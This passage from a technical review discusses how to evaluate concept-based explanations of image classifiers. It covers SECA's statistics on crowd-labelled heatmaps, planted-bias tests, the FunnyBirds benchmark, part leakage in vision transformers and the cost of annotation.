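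V also doesn't show which class a concept is associated with, so an analyst needs to read it alongside the frequencies. In Soilis's data, annotators labelled lobster claws in 80% of lobster images and in no images of the other two classes, which gives a V of 0.85. They labelled tyres in 64% of ambulance images and 61% of van images, which gives a V of 0.02.

The classifier may use the tyres even if their V is low, either to recognise vehicles in general or to tell both classes from the hundreds of others. Soilis compared SECA with ACE, which groups image patches automatically and scores the groups with TCAV. For ambulances, a group of black patches got the highest possible TCAV score of 1, but "black" had a V of only 0.09, because annotators had labelled it in 83% of ambulance images and 75% of van images.

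### Combinations, rules and trees

SECA can also add columns for combinations of labels. "Stripe AND side of vehicle" is 1 if both labels appear in the same image, even in different boxes, whereas "orange stripe" requires both words to describe the same area. Combinations can reveal that the class a part indicates depends on which other labels appear with it. In the tests by Balayn and colleagues, a highlighted side view indicated "ambulance" when annotators also labelled a stripe, and "van" when they also labelled the chassis.

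A combination's score can also come mostly from one of its parts. In one of Soilis's tests, "window AND stripe" had a V of 0.51, but "stripe" alone had 0.49. A combination is worth reporting only if it clearly outscores its best part.

NOT marks the absence of a concept. "NOT stripe" always has the same V as "stripe", because it only swaps the two columns of counts, but NOT is useful in combinations such as "stripe AND NOT flashing light". OR can join related parts into a broader concept. When Balayn and colleagues combined the parts of a shark this way, V rose to 0.83, compared with at most about 0.65 for the individual parts.

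For longer combinations, SECA uses association rules such as "stripe → ambulance". The Apriori algorithm finds frequent combinations without checking them all. If "stripe" is rare, every combination containing it must be at least as rare, so the algorithm skips them. SECA ranks the resulting rules by lift:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{ambulance} \mid \text{stripe})}{P(\text{ambulance})} = \frac{90/120}{150/300} = 1.5$$

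An image with a labelled stripe is 1.5 times as likely to be a predicted ambulance as an image chosen at random.

Any concept that appears in only one class gets the highest possible lift for that class, however rare the concept is. In Soilis's fish data, the top 20 rules all tied at 3.19. One of them, a tench's head together with fingers, covered 10% of the images, while the tench's body covered 25%. A single mistake can also lower a concept's rank. In another test, a concept that appeared in 74 images of one class fell to 11th place because it also appeared, by mistake, in one image of the other class, which reduced its lift from 2 to 1.97. Soilis got more useful rules by requiring each to cover at least 20% of the images, though this excludes rare cues.

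SECA's other tool is a decision tree, which learns to predict the classifier's answer from the table through a series of yes-no questions. For the pedestrian photographs, one branch predicted "male" when annotators had used none of the labels "long", "ear", "background", "black" and "road". It was right for 96% of the 25 images it covered. Such a specific rule may be a coincidence, since the tree had 78 columns to choose from and only 300 images. Balayn and colleagues therefore recommend reading individual concepts only from the top levels of a tree when there are few images. Soilis preferred the statistical tests to both rules and trees, which seems right for a study of this size.

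### Testing many concepts at once

At a p-value threshold of 0.05, about 5% of concepts that have no association with the predictions will pass the statistical tests by chance. With 78 unrelated concepts, that would be about four. Testing combinations produces many more false positives. For the pedestrian photographs, Soilis's full table covered 1,265 concepts and combinations, or 3,932 with NOT. If none were related to the predictions, about 63 of the 1,265 or 197 of the 3,932 would pass.

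SECA's developers also set aside concepts with a V of 0.2 or less. Soilis chose this cutoff because many weaker concepts were rare and came and went with the sample of images, but it also solves most of the multiple-testing problem. On 300 images, a V of 0.2 corresponds to a chi-square of

$$\chi^2 = 0.2^2 \times 300 = 12$$

With two classes, an unrelated concept would reach a chi-square of 12 in only about 1 in 1,900 tests, so we would expect 0.04 false positives among 78 concepts and 0.7 among 1,265. The cutoff is less strict with three classes, where the chance is about 1 in 400. It gives little protection against false positives with 100 images, where a V of 0.2 corresponds to a chi-square of only 4.

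The cutoff can also hide real biases. Suppose annotators label a hospital sign in 11 of the 150 ambulance images and in none of the van images. Its V is 0.195, so SECA sets it aside, even though the classifier may rely on the sign whenever it appears. Someone looking for rare biases should inspect these concepts by hand.

A more flexible solution is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted concepts that are unrelated. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) borrows this idea from genetics, where researchers screen many genes for links to a disease. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) also controls this rate. Both methods use concepts that software extracts from images, but the principle also applies to a table of human labels.

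Another option is to shuffle the predicted classes among the images, repeat the whole analysis and record the highest V. Doing this 1,000 times shows how high a score chance alone can produce, even when many of the combinations overlap.

### Labelling areas that the heatmap left dark

Even a strong association that isn't due to chance may be weak evidence about the classifier. Real ambulances have more stripes than vans, so even a heatmap that highlighted random patches would cover stripes more often in ambulances. "Stripe" could then get a high V even if the classifier didn't use stripes. This problem also affects accurate classifiers, because their predictions nearly match the true classes. Anything typical of an ambulance will therefore be associated with the prediction "ambulance".

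Pooled labels show only correlations, so Biswas adds a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts affect one another and the prediction. For example, a bed may affect both the colours in the picture and the answer "bedroom". The graph could help to separate the effect of an object from the effect of its colour. However, it uses labels from highlighted areas only, so it can't show whether the heatmap highlights beds more often than expected by chance.

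A control could show this. For each photograph, the researcher would choose a second area of the same size that the heatmap left dark. Annotators would label both areas without knowing which was which. The control labels for stripes might come out in two ways:

| Areas | Ambulances with stripes | Vans with stripes | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 90 | 30 | 0.41 |
| Control, if the heatmap doesn't favour stripes | 90 | 30 | 0.41 |
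| Control, if the heatmap favours stripes | 30 | 10 | 0.20 |

If the control areas contain stripes as often as the highlighted ones, the original V of 0.41 reflects only what ambulances look like. If they contain stripes far less often, the heatmap selectively highlights stripes.

Because each photograph supplies both areas, the analyst can compare them directly with McNemar's test, which uses only the photographs where the two labels differ. Suppose 70 ambulance images have a stripe in the highlighted area only, 10 have one in the control area only, and 20 have one in both. The statistic is

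$$\frac{(70 - 10)^2}{70 + 10} = 45$$

This is far above the 3.84 needed for a p-value below 0.05, so the heatmap favours stripes in ambulance images.

The choice of control area matters because heatmaps often highlight the middle of a photograph, where the vehicle is, while a random dark area may fall on the sky. Stripes would then seem important only because the highlights fall on vehicles. One solution is to give the control area the position and shape of the highlight from another photograph in the same class, as long as it doesn't overlap the real highlight.

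The control would roughly double the labelling work, but a researcher could limit it to the highest-scoring concepts. Even with the control, the researcher couldn't tell whether the classifier relies on stripes or the saliency method tends to highlight bold edges.

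## Testing label-based explanations on models with planted biases

When annotators repeatedly label an ordinary classifier's explanations "stripes", researchers cannot check whether stripes drove the classifier's answers. They can address this by planting a bias, tying a cue to one class in the training photographs so strongly that the classifier is likely to rely on it. Annotators should then name that cue in their labels.

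The simplest way to plant a bias is to stamp something on the photographs, such as a date on every ambulance and on no vans. The researcher then knows exactly which pixels hold the cue and can delete it or move it to the vans. The alternative is to resample the dataset, for example by keeping only photographs of ambulances outdoors and vans in garages. The resulting bias is more like those in real datasets, but outdoor photographs also differ in light and viewpoint, and researchers can't cleanly remove the outdoor setting from a picture.

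### Stamps on pedestrians

Balayn and colleagues tested SECA both ways. For the stamps, they trained networks to classify photographs of pedestrians as women or men. The last column shows some of the strongest concepts and their Cramér's V, which measures how strongly each concept is associated with the classifier's predictions.

| Planted cue | Women's photographs | Men's photographs | Concepts recovered (V) |
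|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Date | Date and time | "hour", "minute" (0.93), "day" (0.24) |
| Colour | White date | Yellow date | "yellow year" (0.96), "yellow" (0.94), "white" (0.83) |
| Time and city | Date alone, or date, time and city | Date and time, or date and city | "NOT city AND NOT minute" (0.50), "city AND NOT hour" (0.46), "city AND hour" (0.45) |
| Time and colour | White date, or yellow date and time | Yellow date, or white date and time | "yellow hour" (0.60), "white minute" (0.53), "white hour" (0.52) |

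SECA recovered all four biases. (Anyone reusing the first design should check the images, because the paper puts the time on the men's photographs when it describes the set-up and links it to women in the results.)

The lower scores in the last two rows don't mean that SECA did worse there. Suppose each class is split evenly between its two kinds of stamp. "City AND hour" then appears on 75 of 150 women's photographs and on none of the men's, and even perfect labels give

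$$\chi^2 = 2 \times \frac{37.5^2}{37.5} + 2 \times \frac{37.5^2}{112.5} = 100, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{100}{300}} = 0.58$$

Scores of 0.45 to 0.60 are therefore close to the best possible.

These two designs are also the hardest for an analyst. "City" alone appears on half the photographs in each class, so its V should be about 0, and so should the V of "hour". SECA normally builds pairs only from concepts that are significant on their own. With a perfectly balanced bias, that shortcut would skip the pair that reveals the bias, so it is safer to test every pair.

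### Poses and backgrounds

To plant the orientation bias, Balayn and colleagues kept only photographs of men facing the camera and women seen from behind. "Hair" was then associated with women, with a V of 0.6 to 0.7. "Neck" was associated with men about as strongly, followed by "cheek", "jaw" and "nose". On the original photographs, "hair" was not significant, and the strongest concepts were about long and short hair. The change is in the right direction, but a heatmap that always highlighted heads would also have produced it, because the back of a head is mostly hair.

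For the fish and vehicle tests, Balayn and colleagues compared networks trained on the many classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with the same networks after further training on only the target classes. They planted no biases, but expected the further training to make the networks rely more on backgrounds, such as the water around sharks.

For the fish, the labels after this training included "water" (0.70), "face" (0.65), "grass" (0.58), "trees" (0.47) and "plate" (0.35). The faces presumably belong to the anglers. Balayn and colleagues write that the background concepts were not relevant before the extra training, but their results list "water" at 0.60 and "white plate" at 0.31 for the original network, so grass and trees are better evidence of a change. Labels for parts of the animals also stayed at the top, with "tench body" at 0.90 and "lobster claw" at 0.83.

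The vehicle results are harder to interpret as evidence of bias. The strongest concept changed from "stripe" (0.50) to "light" (0.61), and "cross" reached 0.39. The only clear background concept was "road" (0.32). Either SECA missed most of the bias, or the extra training taught the network to recognise ambulances by sensible features. It is impossible to tell which, because the experiment did not control what the network learned.

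### The comparison with ACE

Balayn and colleagues compared SECA with ACE, the automatic method that groups image patches. ACE shows ten example patches per group, and a person has to work out what they have in common. Balayn and colleagues kept the groups that were statistically significant and had at least five patches in which they could recognise the same thing.

Most of the remaining results were colours. For the fish network with extra training, ACE returned "white or light grey" with a TCAV score of 0.99 and "white or beige" with 0.90. These colours could have come from plates, hands or faces. For the orientation bias, ACE returned dark grey patches of "hair or shirt" for women and light brown skin for men. These results hint at the planted cue but would be hard to interpret without knowing it. SECA identified the hair, the neck and the cheek.

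Part of this gap arises because ACE can give a high score to something that both classes share, such as black patches on vehicles, whereas V identifies differences between the classes.

The judges were not independent either. Balayn and colleagues labelled the heatmaps for SECA themselves, to avoid confusion from crowd work, and also decided which ACE groups were recognisable. They knew which biases to expect and had designed SECA. A later study of ConEx by Elisha and colleagues gives some outside support. Its 58 participants found only 49.5% of ACE's concepts recognisable, against 70.5% for ConEx. But when they had to match a highlighted concept to one of five ACE groups, they chose correctly 58.5% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. ACE's groups therefore seem to be meaningful but hard to name. Elisha and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they did not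 do the judging themselves.

### Three sources of error

A planted-bias test can fail at three points, and a different control isolates each:

| Error | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier did not learn the cue | It recognises ambulances by their shape and ignores the stamp | Delete the stamp or move it to the vans, and see whether the answers change |
| The heatmap is wrong | It highlights the stamp because the stamp is bright, whether or not the classifier uses it | Train a second classifier with the stamp equally common in both classes, and compare the heatmaps on the same photographs |
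| The label is wrong | The annotator overlooks the highlighted stamp, or names the coat beside it | Compare the labels with the stamp's known position, using annotators who don't know about the bias |

To check whether the classifier had learned the cue, Balayn and colleagues looked only at its accuracy on the training photographs. They reasoned that a score close to 1 probably came from the easy cue, but a large network can also reach such a score by memorising photographs.

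Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used a better check. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the biased version, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the balanced version, it was on half of each, and the third version had none. They then tested every network on all three versions. The scores below give the probability that the network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, so guessing gives 0.5:

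| Trained on | Tested on biased | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The network trained on biased photographs lost 0.13 in accuracy when the watermark stopped being informative, and the balanced one lost nothing. That drop is good evidence that the first network had learned to use the watermark, but the absence of a drop would be weaker evidence that it hadn't. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports cases in which heatmaps highlighted watermarks although accuracy on unfamiliar photographs barely changed. Moving the watermark on each photograph and recording how the class score changes is therefore a useful addition to measuring overall accuracy.

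Clark and colleagues also measured how much importance five saliency methods assigned to the watermarked area, relative to the average for the whole photograph. The area got about twice the average when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, regardless of how the network had been trained. In a comparison of the biased and balanced networks, the presence of a watermark explained 61% to 70% of the variation in this measure, and the kind of training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, gave similar results.

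Clark and colleagues discuss a reasonable objection that a network trained on images with watermarks in both classes may need to detect the watermarks to discount them, so some of their importance could be genuine. But watermarks received even more importance in networks trained without them. The study did not include SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, for which the size of the effect may differ.

If a heatmap in SECA's stamp tests highlighted every piece of text regardless of what the classifier used, annotators would write "hour" only for the class that had hours printed on it, and V would be close to 1. In the other three designs, such a heatmap would also produce scores about as high as the ones SECA found. These tests therefore show that the labels and statistics can recover a cue once it is highlighted, but they are weak evidence that SmoothGrad highlighted the right thing. The only hint that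 SmoothGrad was selective is the V of 0.24 for "day" in the first design. The date was on every photograph, so highlighting all text equally should have given a V close to 0.

*H-Sets* (2026) has the same gap. It tested its heatmaps on handwritten digits with a decoy patch linked to the correct answer. The heatmaps highlighted the patch even though the digit was more obvious, but showing whether they would have done so anyway requires a classifier trained on images where the patch is unrelated to the answer.

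A heatmap can also fail because the cue is missing from the photograph. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to recognise sheep by a planted red patch and then often misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM could not show why, since there was no patch to highlight. SECA's NOT columns can reveal such a pattern across many photographs, as "NOT hour" did, but only if the cue appears and is labelled in some of them.

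The researcher can also check whether the annotators' labels are right, because the software that placed the stamp can work out whether the bright area covers it. The researcher can then count how often annotators failed to mention a highlighted stamp and how often they mentioned one that was not highlighted. In the test with times and cities, "coat" was significant, with a V of 0.19, because it appeared next to the text in 13% of women's photographs and 2% of men's. Balayn and colleagues suggest that such concepts are either rare cues or spill from the heatmap. Checking which pixels were bright would help to identify spill, and changing the coats would show whether the network used them.

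Suppose a researcher stamps 150 ambulance photographs. Moving the stamp changes the classifier's prediction for 140 of them. The heatmap highlights the stamp in 120 of those 140, and annotators name it in 90 of those 120. Without the controls, the researcher would know only that the labels recovered the cue in 60% of photographs. With them, the researcher can trace 30 of the 60 failures to the annotators, 20 to the heatmap and 10 to the classifier, so better instructions would help more than a new saliency method.

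### Released datasets

Two collections let other researchers repeat parts of these tests without labelling everything again. *Datasets for the evaluation of explainability methods for computer vision models* has six sets: ambulances and vans, male and female pedestrians, and four versions of a set with lobsters, sharks and trout, each sampled differently to include various biases. The other collection is Balayn's bird set, in which each species has its own bias. Nawar's tests of ARCH on similar bird and fish photographs show examples of such biases, with trees and sky highlighted instead of the bird.

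Both collections include heatmaps and hand-made labels at several levels of detail, so they are useful for testing how annotators describe a heatmap, or how to merge and score the descriptions. They are less useful for separating the three errors. Their listed contents don't include the trained classifier, so a user can't change a photograph and see how that classifier responds. Anyone who trains a new classifier will also need new heatmaps and labels. The biases come from the choice of photographs, so the images have no added stamp that a user could delete.

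### Measuring the importance of each part

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth built virtual birds with removable parts, so that they could measure how much each part matters to any classifier. This method doesn't rely on the classifier learning a single planted cue. The dataset has 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented species. Each species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and the backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints vary.

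Removing a part from an ordinary photograph leaves a strange hole, and the classifier may react to the hole. Hesse and colleagues avoided this by including birds with missing parts in the training images. When a bird could belong to several species because of a missing part, they counted all of those species as correct.

For each part $p$, the calculation compares the importance that the heatmap gives it with the effect of removing it:

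$$\text{PI}_p = \sum_{(i,j) \in p} M(i,j), \qquad \Delta_p = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus p})$$

$\text{PI}_p$ adds up the heatmap's values inside the part, and $\Delta_p$ is the drop in the class score when the part disappears. The correctness score depends on whether the two put the parts in the same order:

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n$$

SD stands for "single deletion", $N$ is the number of images, and $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between the two lists for image $n$. The correlation ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

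| Part | Heatmap total | Rank | Score drop | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 40 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Wings | 25 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Tail | 20 | 3 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Eyes | 10 | 4 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Feet | 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 |

In this invented example, the heatmap ranks the wings too high. The squared differences in rank add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.7, and the image contributes 0.85. A heatmap that ordered the parts at random would average 0.5.

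As Hesse and colleagues acknowledge, the "ground truth" here assumes that the classifier processes each part separately. Suppose the classifier can identify a species from either the beak or the tail alone. Removing one may barely change the score because the other remains, so both seem unimportant even though the classifier relies on them. Removing pairs of parts would reveal this.

Across 24 combinations of classifiers and explanation methods, correctness was generally weak. The methods often found the important parts but put them in the wrong order.

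Even a careful benchmark can give misleading scores. ProtoPNet, a classifier that compares patches of a photograph with stored examples, originally scored only 0.24 for correctness on FunnyBirds. In *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) argued that the score was low because the benchmark turned ProtoPNet's explanations into filled rectangles, some of which covered nearly the whole bird. Using the detailed similarity maps behind the rectangles, they got 0.73. They later found an error in the benchmark's code. After they corrected it, rectangles scored 0.75 and similarity maps 0.83. Opłatek and colleagues say that their conclusions still hold. Similarity maps do still score higher, but their advantage fell from 0.49 to 0.08, so most of the apparent problem came from the coding error.

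FunnyBirds was still in use in 2026. *ProtoQuant* (2026) used it to compare ProtoPNet-style classifiers, and Elisha and colleagues used it to compare ConEx with five other methods. Their correctness scores ranged from 0.54 for RISE to 0.64 for ConEx, with Grad-CAM at 0.56. Since 0.5 is chance, these scores correspond to average rank correlations of only 0.08 to 0.28. ConEx also had some advantage because it used the benchmark's own five parts as its concepts.

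A method that builds its heatmaps by removing parts has an advantage in a test that removes the same parts. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) therefore tested methods on FunnyBirds with changes that the methods had not been built on, such as filling in an area or replacing its texture. Medical researchers can take a similar approach with *FunnyNodules* (2025), a customisable dataset for evaluating explanations.

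### When the beak's features describe the wing

All these tests assume that a highlight on the beak means the model used the beak. This assumption can be wrong for vision transformers, even if the heatmap correctly marks the features that mattered. A transformer repeatedly exchanges information between the patches of an image, so the numbers it stores for the beak's patches may also describe the wing.

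Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, measured this leakage on CUB, the collection of bird photographs, and on photographs of faces. They took the features stored for one part, such as the head, and trained a simple classifier to predict the attributes of every part from them. Their measure, part specificity, is the accuracy for an attribute when using the right part minus the accuracy when using the wrong ones:

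$$\text{PS}_g = \text{mAP}_g(\text{matching parts}) - \text{mAP}_g(\text{other parts})$$

Here $g$ is a part, and mAP (mean average precision) measures, from 0 to 1, how well the features predict the part's attributes. If head features predict wing colour as well as wing features do, the difference is 0.

A small difference doesn't prove leakage, because birds with black heads may really tend to have black wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore repeated the test with each part isolated before the network processed it, so that no information could leak from the other parts. With DINOv3, a widely used pretrained network, isolating the parts raised part specificity on birds from 0.019 to 0.070. On faces, where a hat reveals little about a smile, it rose from 0.036 to 0.266. All the networks they could test both ways showed the same pattern.

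This shows that the head's features contain information about the wing, not that a classifier uses it. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested its use in transformer classifiers that explain their answers by crediting parts of the image. When they painted over a part with a uniform colour, five existing classifiers still gave that part 66% to 86% of its original credit on average, so most of the evidence had come from elsewhere.

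Tomczyk and colleagues also made the classifiers process each part in isolation. The accuracy of one, PDiscoFormer, fell from 88.8% to 55.9% on CUB. Retraining it on isolated parts raised its accuracy to 85.1%, so some of the fall may reflect the unfamiliar input. The parts alone contained nearly enough information, but the original classifier had learned to use the rest of the bird as well. A new classifier that isolates the parts by design reached 91.9%, and the importance it assigned to each part closely matched the effect of removing that part (a rank correlation of 0.94, against at most 0.34 for the other classifiers).

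In an annotation study, the risk is greatest with heatmaps computed from features deep inside a network, such as Grad-CAM applied to a transformer. Suppose birds with yellow beaks in the training photographs usually have blue wings, and the classifier relies on the blue. If the features at the beak also encode the wing colour, Grad-CAM may highlight the beak. The annotator will correctly write "yellow beak", and that label will get a high V, even though recolouring the beak would not change the classifier's answer. Gradients traced back to the pixels, as in SmoothGrad, don't have this problem, though they have the others described above.

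To detect this, the researcher has to cover or recolour the beak in the photographs while leaving the wing alone, then do the reverse. If only the change to the wing lowers the class score, the label "beak" describes where the heatmap was bright rather than what the classifier used.

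## How many images and annotators are needed

Balayn and colleagues labelled 300 heatmaps per classifier in their tests of SECA. They chose that number after a separate study of three things that affect cost: how many images people label, how detailed the labels are, and whether crowd workers or trained annotators write them.

### Why weak concepts need more images

Balayn and colleagues labelled 800 images for each of their three tasks (pedestrians, fish and vehicles). For each task, they used 400 images to produce a reference list of significant concepts, each with its Cramér's V. They drew samples of 20 to 400 images from the other 400, ten times at each size, and compared the results with the reference. Recall is the share of reference concepts also found in a sample, and precision is the share of a sample's concepts that were in the reference.

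For the fish task, 100 images were enough to find the concepts with a V above 0.4. With 200 images, recall was at least 0.9 for concepts with a V above 0.2, and with 300 it was close to 1. The average error in V fell from 0.2 with 20 images to 0.026 with 300. Results for the other tasks were similar, although the pedestrian task required about 20 more images.

These numbers are close to what the statistics predict. Chi-square equals $N V^2$ when concepts are either present or absent, so a weak concept needs many images to pass the significance test. The number of images that gives a concept a 90% chance of passing is roughly

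$$N = \frac{\lambda}{V^2}$$

where $\lambda$ is 10.5 for two classes and 12.7 for three. Halving the strength of a concept therefore quadruples the number of images:

| True V | Images needed with two classes | Images needed with three classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 66 | 79 |
| 0.2 | 263 | 316 |
| 0.1 | 1,051 | 1,265 |

This also explains why precision fell from 0.93 with 200 images to 0.90 with 300. More weak concepts passed in the larger samples, and many of them did not pass in the reference. Most of these mismatched concepts had a V below 0.2, and SECA sets such concepts aside anyway.

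High recall here means that two samples produced the same answer, which could still be wrong. If the annotators never noticed the sky, it would be missing from both lists. The labels also appear to have come from the researchers, so the curves are weak evidence of how many images a crowd would need.

Balayn and colleagues tested only two or three classes and expect that tasks with many more classes would need more images. The chance of finding a rare cue depends on the number of images per class. Suppose the heatmap highlights a hospital sign in 5% of ambulance photographs. If 300 images are split evenly between two classes, 150 show ambulances, and at least one will almost certainly have a highlighted sign. If they are split evenly among ten classes, only 30 show ambulances, and the chance that none has a highlighted sign is 0.95³⁰, or 21%.

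### Three levels of detail

Balayn and colleagues also compared three levels of detail in the names of parts:

| Level | Parts of a lobster | Background | What the analyst can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | "lobster" | "background" | Whether the classifier uses the animal, its surroundings or both |
| Medium | "claw", "antenna" | "food", "nature" | Which parts matter, and what kind of background |
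| Fine | Smaller parts where people can tell them apart | "rice", "tomato" | Which photographs to add or remove |

The medium level was enough to judge whether the fish classifier was behaving sensibly. It showed, for example, that human body parts mattered. Only the fine level showed that the face was the body part most associated with tenches, which someone would need to know to rebalance the photographs.

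Collecting fine labels and merging them later is better, because software can merge "rice" and "tomato" into "food", but splitting "food" again means going back to the images. But fine labels spread the evidence over more concepts, each with a lower V, so an analyst with few images should look at the merged version first.

### Crowd workers against trained annotators

The crowd's labels for the fish photographs revealed the main backgrounds: water for sharks, plates for lobsters, and grass, trees and human body parts for tenches. But at the finest level, the crowd's labels produced 61% of the significant concepts that Balayn and colleagues found with their own labels (recall), and only 48% of the crowd's significant concepts matched the researchers' (precision).

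Balayn and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to vocabulary. They had matched the two lists with software that compares the meanings of words, and it missed many pairs. "Shellfish" and "sauce" counted as missing from the crowd's list, for example, although workers had written "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid". If vocabulary is the explanation, the gap should shrink when the labels become less detailed:

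| Detail in the trained annotators' labels | Precision | Recall | Average error in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Coarse | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Recall rises as expected, but this is weak support because the coarse list is short, and a crowd can cover it by mentioning the three animals, the background and a few colours. Precision barely improves, which seems to count against the explanation, but Balayn and colleagues made only their own labels coarser. The crowd's "dorsal fin" still had to be matched to one of those labels, and the nearest was now "shark". A fair test would merge both sets of labels in the same way, or have both groups label the images again from one shared list. It should also compare two trained annotators who worked separately, because even they might not score much above 0.61 against each other.

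The error in V matters more for a budget. At the finest level it was 0.18, about seven times the error from sampling 300 images. It probably comes partly from unmerged words and partly from things that workers overlooked, and labelling more images in the same way would not fix either problem. A researcher with money left after 300 images would do better to spend it on merging the words properly.

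### Working out the budget

SECA's crowd workers labelled ten images per assignment and took 28 minutes on average. For 300 images with three workers each:

$$\frac{300}{10} \times 3 = 90 \text{ assignments}, \qquad 90 \times 28 \text{ minutes} = 42 \text{ hours}$$

This assumes that every assignment is usable. If a fifth are not, the researcher has to collect about 113 to end up with 90.

Whether to pay for more workers per image depends on how often people overlook things. In the earlier example with 300 images of ambulances and vans, "stripe" had a true V of 0.41. Suppose each worker notices a highlighted stripe 60% of the time, independently of the others, and the researcher keeps every label:

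| Workers per image | Assignments | Hours | Highlighted stripes that someone labels | V for "stripe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 14 | 60% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 60 | 28 | 84% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 90 | 42 | 94% | 0.39 |
| 5 | 150 | 70 | 99% | 0.40 |

Going from three workers to five adds 28 hours, for a total of 70, and hardly changes the score. Those 70 hours would be enough for three workers on each of 500 images. Five workers make more sense for cues that are easy to overlook. If each worker has a 20% chance of noticing the sky, the chance that at least one notices it is 49% with three workers and 67% with five.

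The researcher could also spend the 42 hours on 900 images with one worker each. The V for "stripe" would be only 0.28, but chi-square would be 71, compared with 45 for three workers on 300 images. This design makes it easier to detect that a concept matters, but it gives a worse measure of how much. It also leaves no way to spot a careless worker by comparing answers. By giving a tenth of the images to three workers, the researcher could estimate how much people miss and allow for that in the rest.

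Closed questions take less time each, but a study needs more of them. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, paid crowd workers $0.10 to answer a multiple-choice question about a set of heatmaps, which came to about $8 an hour. That implies 45 seconds per task. At that speed, one question about each of 300 images, with three workers, takes

$$300 \times 3 \times 45 \text{ seconds} = 11.25 \text{ hours}$$

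Four such questions per image would take 45 hours, slightly more than free descriptions. Singla and Feizi's workers had to study several images and write a reason, so a yes-no question about one heatmap should be quicker. If it took 10 seconds, a researcher could ask 16 questions per image in less than 42 hours. With follow-up questions about smaller parts, as in ARCH, an image can quickly reach that number. Adding suggestions and checkboxes to an open form may not save time, since workers in the Toloka experiment took three minutes with or without them.

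### Labelling a feature once

Singla and Feizi reduced the work by asking people about the network's features instead of individual images. Each feature is one unit in the layer just before the class scores. If a unit always responds to the same thing, such as a cross, people can judge it from a few examples, and their answer applies to every image that activates it.

They used a network trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because people find the features of such networks easier to recognise. For each class, they selected the five units that contributed most to the score:

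$$\text{importance}_{c,j} = \bar{r}_j(c) \times w_{c,j}$$

Here $\bar{r}_j(c)$ is the average activation of unit $j$ over the images that the network assigns to class $c$, and $w_{c,j}$ is the unit's weight towards that class. For example, if a unit for crosses has an average activation of 2 on ambulances and a weight of 0.5, its importance is 1. If a unit for wheels has an average activation of 4 but a weight of 0.1, its importance is 0.4.

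Workers saw the five images that activated a unit most strongly, heatmaps of those images, and copies that software had altered to exaggerate whatever the unit responded to. A description of the class and three example photographs appeared next to these. Workers said whether the red region was mostly on the main object, a separate object or the background, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Five workers judged each unit. If most chose a separate object or the background, Singla and Feizi called the feature "spurious", which means it often appears with the object but isn't part of it.

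The instructions first defined a spurious feature as something that could be removed without changing what the object was. Workers then called a dog's legs spurious, since a dog without visible legs is still a dog. Asking instead whether the feature was part of the object solved the problem.

The study covered five units for each of 232 ImageNet classes, or 1,160 class-and-unit pairs. Workers judged 160 of these pairs spurious, across 93 classes. All five units were spurious for space bars, miniskirts and seat belts. Lower-ranked units were spurious more often than the top few, so looking at more than five per class would probably reveal more spurious ones.

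Singla and Feizi then gave each label to the 65 images of the class that activated the unit most strongly, using the unit's activation map to mark the region. This produced a dataset of 52,521 images. The original labels took 5,800 answers, or about 73 hours at 45 seconds each. Having three workers freely describe the same images would take more than 7,000 hours, but it would also produce names for the parts, which this procedure did not.

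To check the spread labels, Singla and Feizi showed workers the five images with the highest activation in each set of 65 beside the five with the lowest, and asked whether both groups of heatmaps focused on the same thing. For 152 of the 160 spurious features (95%), most workers said yes. Comparing the extremes is sensible, because if the weakest images match, the ones in between probably do too. But workers judged the images in groups of five, so they could have missed one odd heatmap, and the 95% figure is a share of features, not images. Singla and Feizi did not repeat the check for the 1,000 features that workers had judged to be part of the object.

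The marked regions also let Singla and Feizi test other classifiers without new labels. They added noise to one region at a time and measured the drop in accuracy. An ordinary classifier recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Noise in any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any part of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. A label alone could not provide this direct evidence that the classifier relied on the surroundings.

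A researcher could add the missing names by asking "What does the red area show?" for each unit. Turning the answers into a SECA table would be harder because the table must record which images lack a concept, and an image outside the top 65 may still contain a weaker example. Units that respond to two unrelated things would also put the wrong name on many images. The method can't find cues that have no location in the image, such as a person's gender.

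### Letting a model propose the labels

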